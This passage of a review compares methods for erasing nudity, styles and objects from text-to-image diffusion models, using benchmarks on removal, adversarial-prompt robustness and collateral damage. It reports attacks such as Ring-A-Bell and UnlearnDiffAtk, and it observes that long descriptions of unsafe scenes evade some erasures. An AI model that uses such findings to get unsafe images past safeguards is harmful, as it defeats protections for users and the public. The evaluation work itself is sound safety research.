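| Method | Body parts detected on I2P | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 665 | – | – | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 123 | 62.38% | 27.18% | 18.23 | 31.03 |
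| UCE | 182 | 94.17% | 50.49% | 17.52 | 31.35 |
| ConceptPrune | 33 | 9.71% | 0.99% | 17.50 | 30.32 |
| STEREO | 9 | 3.88% | 0% | 25.96 | 29.02 |
| TRCE | 18 | 0% | 1.98% | 17.16 | 30.93 |
| ActErase | 6 | 0.06% | 0% | 16.65 | 30.42 |

On ordinary I2P prompts, ConceptPrune cut the number of detected body parts by 95%, close to the 94.1% cut in nude images that Chavhan and colleagues reported. STEREO, TRCE and ActErase removed more, and they left at most 1.5% of the nude images under the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion attacks, so ConceptPrune no longer leads on these tests.

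The UnlearnDiffAtk column is hard to believe as a measure of the full attack, because it gives ConceptPrune a rate of 0.99%, compared with 64.8% in ConceptPrune's own paper. Sun and colleagues define the rate differently, dividing the number of nude images after erasure by the number before it. This should explain only a small part of the difference, since the unedited model shows nudity for nearly all of the usual prompts.

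Stronger evidence is that UnlearnDiffAtk seems to have made the prompts less effective. Sun and colleagues measured 8.89% for ConceptPrune, 34.92% for ESD and 63.17% for UCE on plain I2P prompts, all higher than under the attack. A search against each edited model should do at least as well as the prompts it starts from, so Sun and colleagues probably used one fixed list of adversarial prompts for all the models. In that case, the 0.99% is weak evidence about an attacker who has ConceptPrune's weights, and the 64.8% is the better estimate.

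The ActErase paper also contains errors and doubtful results. It reports an average of 13.17% for ConceptPrune across seven tests, but the figures average 11.29%. For ESD, it reports 59.07%, but the average is 50.63%. The training-free method AdaVD has an FID of 163 and leaves 582 of the 665 body parts. Sun and colleagues blame AdaVD's design for the poor FID, but a faulty run seems at least as likely.

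### Image quality after ConceptPrune and AdvUnlearn

Sun and colleagues' retest also gives ConceptPrune's FID and CLIP score for individual concepts, so its side effects can be compared with AdvUnlearn's. The two papers used different numbers of images, so the table shows the change from each paper's own unedited model. A rise in FID or a fall in CLIP score means worse pictures. CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

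| Removed concept | FID, ConceptPrune | FID, AdvUnlearn | CLIP score, ConceptPrune | CLIP score, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | +0.50 | +2.64 | −1.06 | −2.1 |
| Van Gogh's style | −0.02 | +0.26 | −0.91 | −0.3 |
| Church | +7.55 | +1.36 | −0.90 | −0.6 |
| Tench | +1.22 | +0.56 | −0.40 | −0.4 |
| Garbage truck | +11.33 | +1.22 | −1.35 | −0.6 |

For nudity, AdvUnlearn resists UnlearnDiffAtk much better than ConceptPrune, but ConceptPrune degrades ordinary images less. A developer who mainly worries about ordinary prompts and published lists of attack prompts could reasonably prefer ConceptPrune.

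For objects, ConceptPrune does more damage and is probably less robust as well. Its 0% on garbage trucks may partly reflect general damage to image quality, since FID also rose by more than 11 points. Sun and colleagues' version of ConceptPrune may be harsher than the original, though. Chavhan and colleagues measured an FID of only 17.5 after removing several objects at once, well below the 28.33 that Sun and colleagues measured after removing garbage trucks alone. Yet Sun and colleagues' version did not remove every object more thoroughly. Churches remained recognisable at 13.65% of their original rate, while Chavhan and colleagues found them in 1.9% of images.

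## What independent benchmarks find

The developers of a new method also decide how to run its competitors, and a careless choice can make the new method look better than it is. People who build benchmarks compare other people's methods, so they have less reason to favour one, but their choices of settings, prompts and detectors still change the results a great deal.

### Which methods the benchmarks include

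An early benchmark, *UnlearnCanvas*, covers 60 art styles and 20 objects. After a style is removed, it measures the share of images in which a classifier recognises other styles (in-domain accuracy) and the share in which it recognises objects (cross-domain accuracy). The distinction matters for a method like Scissorhands, which removed styles well but damaged the model's ability to generate objects.

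*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that *UnlearnCanvas* uses only one prompt per concept. Its benchmark, HUB, has 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). A language model listed typical attributes of each concept, such as "War" and "Bloodshed" for violence, then wrote prompts that combined up to three of them. This gave 10,000 English prompts per concept. Another 5,000 are translations into five languages, and 1,000 come from the Ring-A-Bell attack. The paper tests seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

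*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on nudity, violence and horror. It compares 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting three strengths of SLD and two versions of ESD separately. EMMA (Wei and colleagues) tests only five methods, but on many more concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public leaderboard for nudity removal and software that runs 12 methods through the same tests. Two other benchmarks, *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) and *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, deal mainly with damage to related concepts.

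| Benchmark | Forget-Me-Not | DoCo | ConceptPrune | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UnlearnCanvas* | Yes | No | No | No |
| HUB (Moon and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| EMMA (Wei and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Eval-Unlearn leaderboard (Mansi and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the benchmarks in the table tests DoCo or ConceptPrune. The ActErase and CeFlune papers do retest ConceptPrune, but as a comparison for the methods they propose. No benchmark includes both Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn, so the benchmarks don't allow a direct comparison of any two of the four methods. They do provide independent results for Forget-Me-Not and AdvUnlearn, and better evidence about ESD and UCE, the usual baselines.

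### Removing unsafe content

HUB measures precision with a score called pinpoint-ness. For each removed concept, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to it. They generated ten images per word with the prompt "a photo of [word]" and counted how often the image showed what the word names. The table gives the averages for the three kinds of unsafe content.

| Method | Unsafe images | Nearby concepts drawn correctly | Unsafe images under Ring-A-Bell | FID |
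|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.7% | 60.9% | 79.6% | 13.20 |
| SLD | 33.9% | 54.1% | 50.6% | 17.84 |
| Concept Ablation | 43.8% | 45.3% | 58.8% | 16.39 |
| ESD | 34.3% | 12.4% | 47.6% | 15.73 |
| UCE | 60.3% | 57.1% | 78.0% | 13.95 |
| Selective Amnesia | 32.7% | 9.7% | 44.7% | 53.38 |
| Receler | 27.2% | 32.7% | 38.9% | 15.88 |
| MACE | 34.4% | 13.3% | 36.0% | 22.15 |

ESD cut the share of unsafe images almost in half, but the share of nearby concepts that the model drew correctly fell from 60.9% to 12.4%. UCE lost only 3.8 points of precision, probably because it changed so little, and it still produced unsafe images 60.3% of the time. When Moon and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, unsafe images averaged 34.4% for ESD and 60.4% for UCE, with standard deviations of only 0.1 points, so the choice of seed does not explain the gap.

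Some of ESD's lost precision may be harmless, because the words closest to "nudity" could include other words for nudity, which the model is supposed to stop drawing. But ESD lost much more than necessary for the amount of content it removed. Receler removed more and kept 32.7% of nearby concepts, and SLD, which leaves the weights unchanged, removed about as much as ESD and kept 54.1%.

Moon and colleagues found that UCE slightly increased the share of inappropriate images on the I2P prompts, from 33.9% to 35.6%, while ESD lowered it to 18.9%. The detector probably contributes to UCE's poor result. They used Q16, a CLIP-based classifier that detects inappropriate content in general, whereas most earlier tests of UCE counted exposed body parts.

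UCE did far better on concepts with a proper name. The unedited model drew the requested celebrity in 62.8% of images and the requested character in 68.3%, and UCE lowered these shares to 0.1% and 3.4%. It was much weaker on art styles, lowering the share from 63.8% to 36.3%, while ESD lowered it to 9.8% and Receler to 3.8%.

After Concept Ablation removed a celebrity, that person appeared in 2.2% of images from English prompts but in 12.8% of images from translated ones. MACE's protection against unsafe English prompts did not carry over to the other five languages, where it produced unsafe images 35.4% of the time, more than the unedited model's 32.2%.

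HUB's attack results are less informative. For celebrities, styles and characters, Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced the target in only 34% to 44% of the unedited model's images, compared with 63% to 68% for ordinary prompts. Doing well against such a weak attack is little evidence of an edited model's robustness. The attack prompts were more effective than ordinary ones only for unsafe content.

Chen and colleagues used I2P and three smaller sets of unsafe prompts. Before testing any method, they had three experts label each of 8,015 images from the unedited model, which let them check the detectors. NudeNet agreed with the experts about nudity for 81.80% of images. Only 16.04% of the images showed nudity, so a program that always answered "no nudity" would have agreed about 84% of the time. Instead of NudeNet, they used a visual question-answering model to judge whether an image shows each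 kind of content.

The first experiment tested each method on removing nudity, violence and horror together, using 14 keywords (or images generated from them, for methods that need images). In the Ring-A-Bell tests, the methods targeted one theme at a time. The table shows how far the number of unsafe images fell, so higher is better.

| Method | All three themes, ordinary prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | Horror, Ring-A-Bell |
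|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strongest setting | 91.81% | 93.85% | 99.96% | 90.48% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.58% | 92.05% | 99.69% | 83.57% |
| SalUn | 64.00% | 73.72% | 54.19% | 33.97% |
| MACE | 33.51% | 91.91% | 91.71% | 59.52% |
| Concept Ablation | 28.99% | 4.01% | 39.01% | 10.12% |
| UCE | 26.09% | 49.45% | 48.52% | 33.17% |
| ESD-u | 5.44% | 44.33% | 14.92% | 17.03% |

This is good independent evidence for AdvUnlearn. Zhang and colleagues had tested it on nudity, one style and four objects, and it also works on violence and horror. Chen and colleagues call it the most robust method, although SLD's strongest setting did better on all three themes. AdvUnlearn was the most robust of the methods that change the weights, but on nudity it was only about as robust as MACE. MACE damaged ordinary pictures badly, with an FID of 51.24 on COCO captions compared with 17.77 for ESD-u.

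Ring-A-Bell is a poor guide, though, to what an attacker with AdvUnlearn's weights could do. AdvUnlearn also took by far the longest to train, about ten hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, compared with one minute for MACE and about two for UCE. Chen and colleagues add that AdvUnlearn no longer leads on the quality of ordinary images.

The methods also differed in which body parts they suppressed. With AdvUnlearn, detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell by 10.1 percentage points more than detections of feet, armpits and bellies. With SalUn, detections of the first group fell by 6.4 points less than detections of the second, so part of SalUn's apparent success at removing nudity comes from drawing fewer harmless body parts.

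ESD's poor result in the first column mostly reflects how Chen and colleagues ran it. ESD-u reduced unsafe images on I2P by only 6.4% with all 14 keywords, but it reduced nude images on the same prompts by 72.1% when "nudity" was the only keyword. A shorter list did not help as much on violence, where using two keywords gave a reduction of only 15.0%. ESD-u also had the best FID of all the methods, 17.77, but this is much less impressive if the edit barely changed the model.

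AdvUnlearn was less sensitive to the keywords, but using more of them hurt nudity removal and helped violence removal. On I2P it removed 81.6% of nude images with "nudity" alone and 72.1% with four related words. For violence, the longer list raised the reduction from 78.4% to 94.2%.

Filtering the training data reduced unsafe images surprisingly little. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered out explicit images, produced only 2.16% fewer unsafe images than version 1.4 across the four prompt sets. This filter would not be expected to reduce violence or horror, but nudity also fell by only 3.94%, a much smaller drop than NudeNet counts suggested for version 2.0.

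### The concept or only its name

Wei and colleagues tested whether a removed concept comes back when the prompt describes it without naming it. For "dog", one prompt begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions per concept, and people checked that they matched the concepts. It also supplied ten variants of each name, such as "kitten" for "cat". Wei and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt and used a classifier to check for the object. The table shows how often the classifier still found it.

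| Method | Name | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5% | 59.4% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 92.7% | 56.0% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not (on 2.1) | 94.2% | 58.2% | 74.1% | 78.8% |

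For objects, the better methods remove more than the name but clearly less than the whole concept. After MACE, the object almost never appeared when the prompt named it, but it appeared in 29.5% of images from long descriptions, down from 76.8% with the unedited model. UCE removed the object less thoroughly than MACE or ESD when the prompt named it, but did best with long descriptions. This is surprising because UCE edits the response to only a few phrases. However, the edit also affects prompts whose vectors overlap with the target's, and these may include many descriptions.

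MACE lowered the share of unsafe images from 52.9% to 18.6% when the prompt named the category of unsafe content, but only from 39.4% to 34.5% when the prompt was a long description. ESD did somewhat better on long descriptions, at 29.3%. A user who describes an unsafe scene at length can therefore avoid much of the protection without an adversarial attack.

The test is much less useful for celebrities. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right person from only 7.5% of long descriptions, so an edited model scores well even if the edit did nothing. The problem is smaller for styles (10.9%) and logos (15.8%).

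Forget-Me-Not did not measurably remove any of the objects. It had some effect on celebrities, styles and logos, but was not very selective. When it targeted a celebrity, the share of images showing that person fell from 90.5% to 78.0%, while the share for randomly chosen other celebrities fell almost as much, from 81.7% to 69.8%. When it targeted a style, the classifier found that style in 23.8% of images and other styles in 17.2%, down from about 53% for both. On this evidence, Forget-Me-Not mostly made the model worse at styles in general. Wei and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the other methods on 1.4, which makes comparisons between methods less certain, but each before-and-after comparison here uses a single version.

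### How the weighting decides the ranking

Moon and colleagues found no method that was best at everything. They ranked seven methods on nine measures and averaged the ranks. UCE came first with 2.8, followed by Receler (3.3), SLD and Concept Ablation (both 3.7), ESD (4.0), MACE (4.9) and Selective Amnesia (5.7), even though UCE ranked sixth for removing the target and sixth for resisting attacks.

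This happened because five of the nine measures concern image quality, agreement with the prompt or precision, and only three concern removal (with ordinary, translated and adversarial prompts). On those three alone, Receler has an average rank of 1.0 and ESD 2.3, while UCE is second to last with 5.7. But Receler came last at drawing the rest of a prompt after removing the target. The better choice depends on whether the developer cares more about removal or about preserving other images.

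Rankings also depend on how results are averaged. MACE ranks fifth for general image quality when the four types of concept are weighted equally, but among the best three when the 33 individual concepts are. Its FID was about 13 for celebrities, styles and characters but 22.15 for unsafe content, which is one of the four types but includes only three of the 33 concepts.

The ninth measure is computing time, and the reported figures vary widely. Removing a concept with MACE took more than two hours in HUB, about a minute and a half in EMMA and one minute in the tests by Chen and colleagues, where it was the fastest method that changes weights. HUB's figure includes preparing the training data, and the GPUs also differed. EMMA also reports that UCE slowed image generation from 2.5 seconds to between 5 and 20 seconds. UCE only changes the numbers in existing matrices, which adds no computation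 to image generation, so the slowdown must have come from the software or hardware setup.

Eval-Learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* makes its weighting explicit. It combines a safety score S and a quality score Q into

BenchScore(α) = α · S + (1 − α) · Q

and gives the result for α = 0.6 and for α = 0.4. Methods appear in order of the average of the two, which amounts to equal weights. The leaderboard gives no formulas for S and Q, but its two published scores are enough to calculate them:

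S = 3 · BenchScore(0.6) − 2 · BenchScore(0.4)

Q = 3 · BenchScore(0.4) − 2 · BenchScore(0.6)

For example, ESD's scores of 0.6474 and 0.5425 give S = 0.857 and Q = 0.333. The table includes seven of the twelve methods. SSD (selective synaptic dampening) weakens weights that matter mainly for the unwanted data, and TraSCE steers the image during generation. The three attack columns show success rates, so lower is better, and the last two show the calculated scores.

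| Position | Method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score | S | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SSD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 157.90 | 25.48 | 0.887 | 0.728 |
| 2 | MACE | 4% | 0% | 8% | 133.17 | 26.35 | 0.765 | 0.842 |
| 4 | UCE | 6% | 10% | 8% | 129.66 | 27.16 | 0.651 | 0.867 |
| 5 | AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0% | 25% | 126.15 | 25.83 | 0.729 | 0.763 |
| 6 | SAFREE | 16% | 10% | 33% | 133.61 | 26.27 | 0.473 | 0.965 |
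| 9 | ESD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 242.05 | 21.36 | 0.857 | 0.333 |
| 11 | TraSCE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 230.96 | 16.69 | 0.929 | 0.047 |

AdvUnlearn ranks fifth overall, but fourth when safety is weighted at 0.6 and sixth when it is weighted at 0.4. ESD ranks ninth overall, although none of the three tests brought nudity back in its model. On safety alone, TraSCE ranks first, ESD third and AdvUnlearn eighth. On quality alone, SAFREE ranks first, AdvUnlearn sixth and ESD tenth. ESD overtakes AdvUnlearn when safety is weighted above about 0.77.

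ESD's low ranking is reasonable, because a developer could hardly use a model with images this poor. Eval-Learn's *Concepts*, a guide to the software, warns that perfect erasure with a collapsed CLIP score means the method has erased too much. But this version of ESD seems unusually destructive. ESD's FID was 13.68 in the paper that introduced the method and 17.77 in tests by Chen and colleagues.

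The safety score, S, is also hard to interpret. ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers all have attack success rates of zero on the three tests, yet their S scores are 0.857, 0.929 and 0.750. SSD scores higher than ESD even though one of SSD's attack success rates is above zero. S must therefore depend on something besides these three rates. Mansi and colleagues list two measures that the leaderboard leaves out, the P4D attack and a combined measure of erasure and retention, and either could explain the differences.

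A bigger problem is that the tests appear to use few prompts. All the I2P rates on the leaderboard are multiples of 2%, the Ring-A-Bell rates are multiples of 10%, and the MMA-Diffusion rates are consistent with multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests about 50, 10 and 12 prompts respectively. According to Eval-Learn's *ASR I2P* documentation, the I2P test uses up to 500 prompts by default, but users can change the limit.

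The FID column supports the same conclusion. Eval-Learn's *FID* gives 10 to 30 as the typical range for unedited Stable Diffusion and says that scores from 50 or fewer images are not meaningful. Every method on the leaderboard scores above 126, including several that barely changed the FID in other tests. A small sample probably inflated all twelve values. ESD's low CLIP score suggests that its pictures really were worse, but the differences of a few points between AdvUnlearn, UCE and MACE mean very little.

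If the inferred counts are right, MMA-Diffusion succeeded in three of 12 attempts against AdvUnlearn (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%). It succeeded in none of 12 against ESD, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would occur about 22% of the time if the two models were equally robust.

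## Damage to concepts that should have been kept

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, removing "cat" with Receler reduced the share of recognisable tigers from 100% to 27% and of recognisable lynxes from 94% to 12%. Houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100%. A retention test built on everyday captions would show almost no change, because such captions mention houses far more often than lynxes.

### Why FID can miss the damage

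FID can be very small when an edit damages only a few images. If FID is computed on a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an edit that shifts that feature by 3 in every image gives an FID of 9. If the edit shifts it in only 1% of the images, the mean moves to 0.03 and the standard deviation to about 1.044, so FID is only about 0.003. The damaged share is 100 times smaller, but FID is about 3,000 times smaller. Li and colleagues, who introduced TICoE, note that most concepts in COCO are only weakly related to the categories they erased.

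FID also doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, removing Van Gogh's style with MACE improved FID from 14.12 to 12.60. Yet CLIP recognised stars in only 5% of the images generated from prompts for stars, down from 89%.

The features are another weakness. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that networks trained to recognise objects learn to disregard texture and sharpness, which people notice. Most of these networks also average their features over the image, which can hide a local fault such as a misplaced leg. Replacing Inception with CLIP solves neither problem. According to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026), resizing and JPEG compression also affect FID, and in extreme cases FID improves as image quality falls.

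FID is more useful when researchers compute it on pictures of neighbouring concepts, as DoCo's developers did. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) also does this for a new erasure method. After the method removed Snoopy, FID was 4.43 for Mickey Mouse and 1.95 for dogs, so pictures of the related cartoon character had changed more.

### EraseBench

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *EraseBench*, built a benchmark of over 100 concepts and 1,000 prompts to measure damage to neighbouring concepts. They presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision under the title *Erasing More Than Intended?*. A language model proposed related concepts, and people discarded those that image generators struggled to draw. The benchmark covers four relationships:

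- objects that look alike, such as cats and tigers
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of one category, such as goldfish and guppies
- things that people often mention together, such as locks and keys

Amara and colleagues call the third group "subset-superset", but a guppy is not a kind of goldfish, so it mostly tests close relatives.

The table shows how often CLIP recognised each concept in images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 after one concept at a time was removed from the model. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the others. "Synonyms" includes subtypes such as "tabby" for "cat".

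| Method | Erased object | Synonyms | Similar objects | Similar artists | Same category | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 92.1% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 36.7% | 57.5% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 66.9% | 70.7% |
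| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 60.1% | 64.6% |

UCE preserved related concepts best but removed the least of the target concept. AdvUnlearn removed much more, but it cut recognition of similar artists from 69.1% to 27.4%. In AdvUnlearn's own paper, removing Van Gogh's style raised FID by only 0.26, which did not reflect such damage.

The AdvUnlearn results may not represent the full method. Amara and colleagues report about 1.1 hours of training per concept on an A100 GPU, compared with 22 hours on an A6000 in the original paper. The faster GPU is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, so they probably trained for fewer steps or used a weaker inner attack.

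A method can also damage related concepts without removing the target. After ESD, UCE and MACE had supposedly removed "seal", CLIP recognised seals in 67% to 74% of images, up from 53%. Its recognition of sea lions fell from 94% to between 62% and 79%.

CLIP may still recognise a badly drawn lynx, so Amara and colleagues also used a score, trained on human feedback, that measures how free an image is of visible distortions. After the removal of "cat", this score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. With UCE, neighbouring concepts remained recognisable, but their image quality dropped about as much as with the other two methods. Typical faults were misaligned body parts, cropped subjects and blur.

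Eleven people from the researchers' institution compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that should have survived, with one image in each pair from the original model and one from the UCE model. They generally preferred the quality of the original model's images and saw fewer distortions in them, but the two models were closer in how well their images matched the labels. Nine other people gave similar answers for AdvUnlearn. The study is small, but it randomized the order within each pair, and its results agree with the automatic scores.

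Attempts to prevent the damage had limited success. Amara and colleagues added neighbours such as "tiger" and "panther" to the retain set when they erased "cat". This partly restored the neighbours, but distortions remained and cats gradually reappeared. Using "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor for Van Gogh did not reliably help other styles. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms worked better, with an average distortion score of 78.3 instead of 71.9, perhaps because the synonyms define the target more clearly.

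### SEE: surviving subclasses and misplaced attributes

The SEE benchmark, from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, combines 79 COCO objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. "Car", for example, yields 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". The full set has 5,056 prompts, with four images for each. The researchers tested six methods, mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and evaluated the images with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

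The next table shows the CLIP results. The "erased" column includes every variant of the target, such as "red car" when the target is "car". The last column comes from prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the erased one. It shows how often the other object took on that attribute.

| Method | Erased concepts still drawn | Other concepts drawn correctly | Attribute on the wrong object |
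|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The methods mostly failed to remove whole categories. After AdvUnlearn erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced one 93.2% of the time, compared with 95.7% before. The figure for kitchen objects was 64.9%. A developer could reduce this problem by listing cars, buses and other subclasses as separate targets instead of relying on one general word.

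Attributes often moved to another object when the one they described disappeared. With "bench" erased, "a wooden bench and a bird" produced a wooden bird. The edited models misplaced size most often, but the unedited model already did so 55.3% of the time. The misplacement rate for colour rose from 20.4% in the unedited model to between 45.5% and 50.1% for the four methods with separate figures.

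SEE's low figures for other concepts are harder to accept as a general measure of damage. They average over prompts for all objects outside the target, most of which are unrelated to it. In EraseBench's published examples, unrelated objects survived perfectly. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* also found that ESD, UCE and AdvUnlearn kept at least 97% of the original accuracy on unrelated objects. SEE's attribute words may explain part of the difference. After "green broccoli" was removed, the models could no longer draw a green handbag, which suggests that the edit had damaged "green". Damage to closely related concepts is easier to believe. After "cup" was removed, recognition of wine glasses fell from 91.2% to between 41.5% and 47.4%.

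### People, stars and fresh water

Some harmless concepts look nothing like the target but usually appear with it. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, from June 2026, calls these concepts CARE and tests one for each of three targets: people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh and fresh water for tench.

The CARE score is the share of images in which CLIP ranks the right concept first:

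CARE score = (images for which CLIP ranks the concept first) / (all images)

The prompts name the concept directly, as in "a calm depiction of stars", and CLIP picks a label from "stars" and 80 unrelated object names. The scores correlated strongly with human counts (r = 0.905). FID is in brackets.

| Method | People, after nudity removal | Stars, after Van Gogh removal | Fresh water, after tench removal |
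|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.97 (14.12) | 0.89 (14.12) | 0.95 (14.12) |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.95 (13.95) | 0.85 (13.90) | 0.95 (13.42) |
| ESD | 0.89 (13.75) | 0.77 (14.47) | 0.83 (13.18) |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 (15.53) | 0.76 (14.04) | 0.66 (14.26) |
| STEREO | 0.11 (17.83) | 0.31 (18.17) | 0.62 (15.87) |
| ReCARE | 0.94 (13.85) | 0.90 (16.24) | 0.97 (14.32) |

Forget-Me-Not preserved people and fresh water well, largely because it removed so little. After the removal, the model still drew tench in 92.6% of images, compared with 96.8% before.

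AdvUnlearn's score of 0.36 for people would be a serious loss, but the evidence for it is mixed. When the researchers replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar network, AdvUnlearn scored 0.80, the highest of all, while the unedited model scored only 0.47. Yet they conclude that AdvUnlearn remains the weakest under SigLIP, so either the table or the text is wrong. People appear in a large share of COCO's photographs, so if AdvUnlearn were generally unable to draw them, FID should have risen by much more than 1.4 points. The loss may be concentrated in bare prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait", which are close to "a nude person".

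ReCARE, the remedy in the same paper, finds the harmless words automatically:

1. Generate 500 images of the target, and use CLIP to find the 50 words closest to each image.
2. Keep the 100 most frequent words and sort them into six clusters.
3. Discard the cluster closest to the target and the one farthest from it.
4. Remove words in the remaining clusters that still resemble the target, such as "stripped" for nudity.
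5. Train the model to keep its response to the remaining 40 to 70 words, while moving its response to the target towards theirs and away from the harmful direction.

The process takes 28 minutes on an H100 GPU. With nudity removed, ReCARE scored 0.94 for preserving people, and the CCE attack succeeded 11.14% of the time against ReCARE and 19.55% against STEREO. Without the filtering in the third and fourth steps, the CARE score was 0.88 and the attack succeeded 27.05% of the time.

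The test favours ReCARE, because its lists of protected words include "person" for nudity and "stars" for Van Gogh. Good scores on those words don't show that it protects other harmless concepts equally well. STEREO's performance also depends heavily on the choice of anchor word. With the anchor "person", a detector found people in 64% of images for the prompt "A person", but with "figure" it found them in 92%.

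### How much of the damage is unavoidable

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* argues that some damage follows from the way a model represents concepts. Prompts for horses and donkeys produce similar activations in the U-Net, so an edit that moves the activations for horses also moves some of those for donkeys. Let κ be the fraction of the target's region of activations that overlaps with other concepts. The paper derives the bound

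γ ≥ κ · (1 − ε) / L

where γ is the average shift in activations for other concepts, ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and L says how strongly a shift in activations can change the picture. If κ is above zero, ε and γ can't both be zero.

The estimated overlap was 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs, so the bound predicts about 3.3 times as much disturbance from removing "dog" as from removing "castle". With STEREO, the measured shift in neighbours' activations was 3.4 times as large, close to the prediction. None of the 13 methods tested removed more than 90% of the target while keeping more than 80% of the original accuracy on neighbours. AdvUnlearn removed 98.5% and kept 71.5%.

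The proof assumes that a successful edit must move every activation in the target's region by some minimum amount. It also bounds the shift in activations rather than visible damage, and a shifted activation may still produce a good image of a donkey. Some loss may be unavoidable, but the methods differ too much for all of it to be unavoidable. STEREO kept only 18.0% on neighbours, while CPE, which explicitly protects other concepts, kept 71.9% with almost the same removal of the target (99.6% against 99.8%).

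### Whether the loss is acceptable

Amara and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet ready for real-world deployment. Their results support this conclusion if a developer promises to remove one concept and leave everything else intact. But most of the concepts they tested, such as cats, goats and lemons, don't need to be removed for safety. A company that wants to prevent sexual images might accept worse pictures of swimwear or classical statues.

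The value of an edit depends partly on how often users ask for the concepts it damages. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for the target and 5% ask for its neighbours. With AdvUnlearn's averages from *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, an edit would prevent about 9,850 unwanted images per million prompts and spoil about 14,250 wanted ones. That is worthwhile if preventing one unwanted image matters more than keeping about one and a half good ones, as many developers would probably say it does for sexual or violent images. But if the damage extended to people in general, who appear in far more than 5% of prompts, the edit could easily do more harm than good. The paper's averages come from castles and four animals, and it did not test harmful concepts.

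Damage to other concepts is harder to justify when removing artists' styles. Removing Van Gogh's style prevents no physical or sexual harm, while losing Cézanne's and Bernard's affects users who never asked for a Van Gogh. ConceptPrune's loss of other dog breeds after removing "English springer" is similarly hard to justify. "Not ready" therefore seems right for precise removal of styles and objects, but too sweeping for nudity, where a developer could reasonably use an imperfect edit after checking that the model can still generate ordinary pictures of people.

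## Whether removal survives later fine-tuning and close inspection

An edited model that no longer generates churches may have lost its knowledge of churches, or it may have kept that knowledge but lost its link to the word "church". The images look the same either way, but the difference matters once the weights are public, because any remaining knowledge can resurface when a user fine-tunes the model on something unrelated. Whether a concept stays removed after such training is called persistence.

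### Gone or only blocked

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* calls these two cases destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance, and proposes several ways to tell them apart. In one test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for an image of a church, and the edited model runs the rest. If the edit only broke the link from the word to the concept, the edited model should still finish the church. The test is useful for inspecting a model, not attacking it, since anyone who has the original can already generate churches.

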